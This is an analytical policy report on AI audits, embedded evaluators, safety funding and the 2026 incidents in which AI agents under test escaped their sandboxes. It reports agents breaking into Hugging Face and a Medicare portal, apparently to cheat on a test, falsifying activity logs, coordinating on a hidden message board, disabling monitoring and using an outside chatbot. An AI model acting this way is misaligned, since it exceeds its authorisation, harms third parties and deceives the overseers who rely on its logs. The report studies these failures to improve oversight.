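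Document reviews can also be useful, within limits. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and tries to mark each conclusion that rests on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public version.

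### Who pays the auditor

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as it will under the Illinois law, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a serious problem, and that governments can fix it. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested another system on a randomly selected group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to give a factory a false pass, and the factories then reduced their pollution.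 The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the change in payment mattered on its own.

A central fund would be fairly easy to copy for AI, since Illinois already plans to charge developers for the cost of its scheme. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because so few are qualified, and rechecking their work would require someone able to repeat it. Brundage and colleagues propose other protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002 after the Enron scandal. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

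### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further than most earlier outside testing. OpenAI says it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that their tests of GPT-5 covered areas such as deception and cyberattacks. Those testers studied a particular ability of a particular model. On 12 September, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

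The White House Accord followed on 29 September. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord recommends internal controls, a team to monitor them, a board committee and outside auditors, and states that "it may make sense to codify" these steps later. The accord was a change for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

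Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to arrangements like this one, in which the evaluator has other significant business with the company it evaluates.

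Anthropic's agreement with METR is considerably stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

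"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people can't read everything, but tax inspectors find a good deal of fraud by sampling, provided they choose the sample. The number of evaluators in the METR agreement matters less than outsiders' ability to follow a suspicion through the company's systems.

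On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

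This access is substantial, since it includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where an assessment needs them, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff will spend four months at OpenAI, but that the company selects the employees they may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak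 to other employees.

Employees may find it difficult to talk to outside assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an assessor less. Companies still need some rules on what employees share, because evaluators could accidentally leak valuable secrets. A written list of subjects that any employee may raise with an assessor without asking permission would protect both interests better than a list of approved people.

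Publication is the other point of conflict. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before a report appears. That delay makes sense for a security flaw an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, where it mainly helps the company.

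The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors. But he noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The Accord asks for outside auditors but doesn't promise them the same access as an employee. If he is right about what OpenAI is doing, the government-approved Accord has made it easier for the company to retreat from Altman's stronger pledge.

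### What public research money buys

Institutes and auditors both rely on testing methods, but a developer has limited reason to pay for a better way to measure dangerous abilities. Its competitors would benefit just as much, and the new method might make its own model look worse. Public money can fill this gap. The UK institute, for example, gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models, so an auditor or a small laboratory doesn't have to build its own. Public money can also support universities, which train the people whom regulators, auditors and companies all want to hire.

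The institute's largest effort to fund outside researchers is the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million. Its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. Some of this money is private, including £5.6 million pledged by OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are partners, and Canada's AI Safety Institute also contributes.

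| Funder | Programme | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | £240 million over several years, in the 2025 Spending Review |
| UK and partners | Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 |
| UK | Safeguarded AI, on mathematical guarantees of safety | £59 million |
| US | The institute that became CAISI | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
| US | National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million from 2023, partly from philanthropy |
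| EU | Contracts to help the AI Office test general-purpose models | About €9 million, offered in 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 |

These sums cover different periods and partly overlap, so they can't be added up. They also leave out safety research funded within larger budgets. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds work on trustworthy AI but doesn't clearly separate safety from the rest.

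Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, Tom's Guide reports. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, while Canada's institute gets about C$10 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the companies may not spend what they expect to and they decide what counts as safety. A company might reasonably include work that stops a chatbot from giving wrong answers, which protects customers and also helps sales. Public funders usually expect researchers to publish, whereas a company can keep its results private. But company researchers can study the most capable models directly, while university researchers may have to use weaker ones even with a large grant.

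The main complaint about public funding is that it arrives too late. The Alignment Project made its first grants about seven months after its launch. The UK institute estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate they would have grown almost threefold in that time. A grant to study one model's weaknesses could easily still be running after the model has been replaced.

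This objection is stronger against some kinds of project than others. The institute could test Mythos Preview quickly in April 2026 because it had been building and improving its cyber tests since 2023. Governments therefore get more from early, steady spending on methods and people than from a large grant after an incident. Some work also takes years whatever the budget, such as developing the tamper-proof records that a level 4 audit would require, and it will be finished too late if it starts only when the need is urgent.

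Funding cannot replace access or legal power, and conditions on research grants would not apply to developers that rely on private investment. Contributions from the companies enlarge the budget, but a fund that came to depend on them might avoid research that its donors would dislike.

### Reading a good result with care

Suppose a testing institute makes 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and fails every time. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 1%, so the institute can't confidently rule out a rate that high. If people made a million similar attempts, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 successes. The calculation assumes that the institute's attempts resemble those of real attackers and that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

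The number of tests is an equally poor guide to whether testing makes anyone safer. CAISI's 40 evaluations might have led developers to fix dozens of serious flaws, or might have confirmed what the companies already knew. CAISI could publish, perhaps a year later, how many problems it reported and how many the developers fixed, without describing any of them. Research funders could similarly count how often auditors and institutes use the methods they paid for, which budget figures don't show.

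## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how each instrument responded

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests. Within a few months, these events required responses under company policies and state laws, and from outside evaluators and federal agencies.

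### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to contain them. The models escaped the sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less powerful model, was also involved.

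The known damage was small. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of hacking ability, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

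| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents under test reach the open internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| June | Agents reach the Australian Medicare portal |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
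| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

OpenAI staff noticed more than six weeks before the break-in that the company's models had reached the internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Although staff had seen part of the problem, nobody stopped the tests. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

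The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying law.

OpenAI also reported that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. The company was therefore monitoring its customers more closely than its own tests of a more powerful model. Safety frameworks usually call for stronger safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous, which is too late if the test itself causes the harm.

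### Companies disclosed, paused and resumed

Before the end of July, Anthropic said its Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. It later reported a fourth case. The public learned far more from these disclosures than it had about any earlier failure of this kind.

But the companies didn't disclose everything. According to Mission Local (2026), Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and many of the 80 may not have been successful attacks. If both figures count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of them.

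OpenAI said on 18 August that it had also tightened containment and slowed some training while it checked whether its safeguards worked, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). It paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was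 confident it had better safeguards.

Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than a short pause in training would have, because the company had already paid to develop the model and its rivals could keep selling theirs. Anthropic made a similar choice when it paused releases in November.

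### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI allowed two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face's investigators thought they were looking for the answers.

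METR's investigation report quoted the models' written reasoning, while OpenAI's report contained almost none of it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. METR's report was more informative in at least this respect, because the written reasoning is some of the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did, although it may not fully reflect how a model reached a decision.

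However, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public could therefore learn a good deal about the agents from their report, but very little about what managers did. Even a level 2 audit under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose would include records of decisions, which might have shown who knew about the escape in May and why the tests continued.

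The embedded evaluators that both companies promised in September may be more likely to notice such warnings early. After an accident, though, an investigator needs to be able to question the company's decisions, and a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to allow that.

Public testing institutes had no obvious way to prevent the break-in. The voluntary scheme the US government set up in June gives it access to models shortly before release, but OpenAI had no plan to release the research model that did most of the damage.

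Standards bodies had little to offer either. CAISI's initiative on agents began only in February, and AI agents had no established equivalent of the containment levels that NIH set for DNA research in 1976. Public research funding could help develop better containment, but a grant made in July would not have produced it that summer.

### California's reporting law did not apply

S.B. 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

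The act's definitions largely explain this. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but the known damage was far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe.

The legislature had considered a broader law but limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report that it had lost control of its agents.

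The hack might also have been reportable under the act's clause on deceptive models, because the agents had falsified their logs. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to argue that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it is much less clear that it did.

The public also can't tell whether OpenAI or any other developer has filed a report about something else, because these reports are confidential. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same template as California's, so they may have a similar gap.

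Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that S.B. 53 aims to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use in later policies. The report recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In this case, the evidence came mostly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI chose, and California's reporting rule added nothing that the public could see.

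On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the act to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover an agent that escapes and only uses an outside chatbot, as one did a month later, even though such an escape is the kind of early warning that OpenAI failed to act on in May.

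Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both S.B. 53 and the vetoed S.B. 1047, believes S.B. 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Governor Newsom to veto it, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Newsom's office replied to critics that he had signed S.B. 53, which the state can update as threats change.

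Wiener's claim is hard to verify. An auditor might have told OpenAI to isolate its tests better, but an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed in a few weeks. A shutdown switch would have helped only if someone had decided to use it. The stronger case for S.B. 1047 is that it would have helped outsiders get information, because an auditor with a legal right of access would not have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate what happened in May.

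### A lawsuit under older laws

States could still act without a reporting duty. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all material about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Iowa's attorney general led the group, although Iowa has no frontier safety law like California's.

Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

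The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), less than the maximum for a single violation of S.B. 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement.

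The other remedies Bonta seeks matter more. He wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). S.B. 53 gives no official the power to order particular safeguards, whereas a court may be able to order them under the older laws. But a judge without much technical expertise would have to decide what counts as a secure test environment, and a decision could take years.

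Part of the case depends on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company misleadingly assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If he wins, a voluntary safety promise will have helped the state enforce the law.

The suit could also make companies less candid, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that some of its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. The nuclear industry's inspectors faced the same problem with reports they sent to the whole industry. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report incidents and limiting how far prosecutors can use those reports against them, while keeping penalties for hiding an incident.

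### Federal and Australian inquiries

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC can demand documents, but it would still have to connect any violation to a law, such as the ban on deceptive practices.

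Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then, members of Congress had demanded important records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but requests from individual members have no legal force. The EU's AI Office, whose requests carry the threat of a fine, did get answers from OpenAI.

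Australia's problem was different because the Medicare portal belonged to its own government. OpenAI's staff knew in May that models under test had reached the internet, although they did not necessarily know what the agents did in June. A parliamentary hearing took up the case. American state law would have done little for Australia even with a lower reporting threshold, because companies send their S.B. 53 reports to California and the act gives the owner of a compromised system no general right to a warning. A foreign government that doesn't detect an intrusion itself may therefore depend on the developer to disclose it. Governments could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter.

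### The White House Accord

The White House first brought the leading AI companies together on 4 August to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Eight weeks later, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

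The one-page text contains four layers of control. On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates for them, which CNA (2026) lists.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models in training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | How strict the controls must be | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
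| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Get an independent assessment of the controls | Who qualifies, how they test and whether anyone publishes the result | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports and see that the company fixes problems | What to do about a serious finding | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

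The National Law Review explains that the Accord carries no penalties and that no agency supervises it. The public may have to take a company's word that it passed its audit. The Accord also does not mention sharing information about risks with governments, which even the 2023 promises included.

The accord is in one respect more demanding than the older promises, because it commits companies to results. The signatories agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Outsiders could therefore see when a company breaks this promise, provided they hear about the incident. The auditors must also assess whether the controls work, not just whether they exist.

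The timetable is fast, but each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as those standards, though the companies only "aim" to meet that date. The first round will probably show which companies have appointed people, but it can't show much about whether the controls work.

The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities was due within 120 days of the group's announcement on 4 October (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*). That deadline falls around the beginning of February, just after the Accord's last milestone, so the task force could use the companies'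 progress to decide whether to recommend a law.

A company's promise under the Accord might already have some legal force, because a false claim that its controls work could break S.B. 53 or consumer protection law. But a prosecutor would need to learn what the auditor had found.

### Restraint or discretion

Defenders of the companies can point out that no US law required them to stop work. OpenAI announced its first pause four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, faster than almost any legislature could have acted. The companies also gave up something of value, particularly with the shelved model.

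Some legislators who want stronger laws also see a role for voluntary action. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois acts asked the leading developers to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but said such an agreement could not replace legislation.

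Critics can still object that the companies kept control of every important decision. OpenAI decided which 18 days the investigators could examine, which incidents to announce and when its largest training run was safe to resume. Another agent escaped 23 days after that run restarted. The escape may have happened in a different run, but it shows that the safeguards OpenAI had added by then were not enough.

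The pauses show that these companies will accept some setbacks after a public failure. They are weaker evidence of what a company does when nobody outside knows about a problem. The seven weeks between OpenAI's discovery in May and Hugging Face's disclosure in July are more relevant here, and the tests continued during that time. OpenAI's staff may not have understood how serious the signs were, but a rule requiring them to stop and investigate any escape would not have depended on their judgement.

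It is also unclear why the companies paused. Within a few weeks they faced public alarm, demands from 15 attorneys general, newly enforceable EU rules and their own worries about their models. Legal pressure might have been decisive, or OpenAI might have paused without it. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies do more when they expect a law, but that prediction can't be tested with a single summer in which all these pressures coincided.

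### Counting incidents that companies report themselves

The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of which company is safest. Suppose one developer's agents escape 50 times and its monitoring catches 40 of the escapes, while another developer's agents escape 200 times and its monitoring catches 10. If both publish everything they find, the more careful company reports four times as many incidents. OpenAI's long list could reflect poor containment, better monitoring after July, or both.

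We also can't estimate from these incidents how often agents escape, because nobody has published the number of tests or defined "escape" consistently. Most known cases happened during tests, some of them with safeguards turned off. They are weak evidence of how often the same models would escape in ordinary use, and even weaker evidence about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

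It is also unclear whether S.B. 1047, compulsory audits or a federal regulator would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that California had a reporting law in force but it did not cover the most widely discussed AI incident of the year. Lawmakers could fix this without waiting for better evidence on other questions, by requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment, whether or not it causes harm. If developers also had to report how many tests they ran, regulators could start to compare companies.
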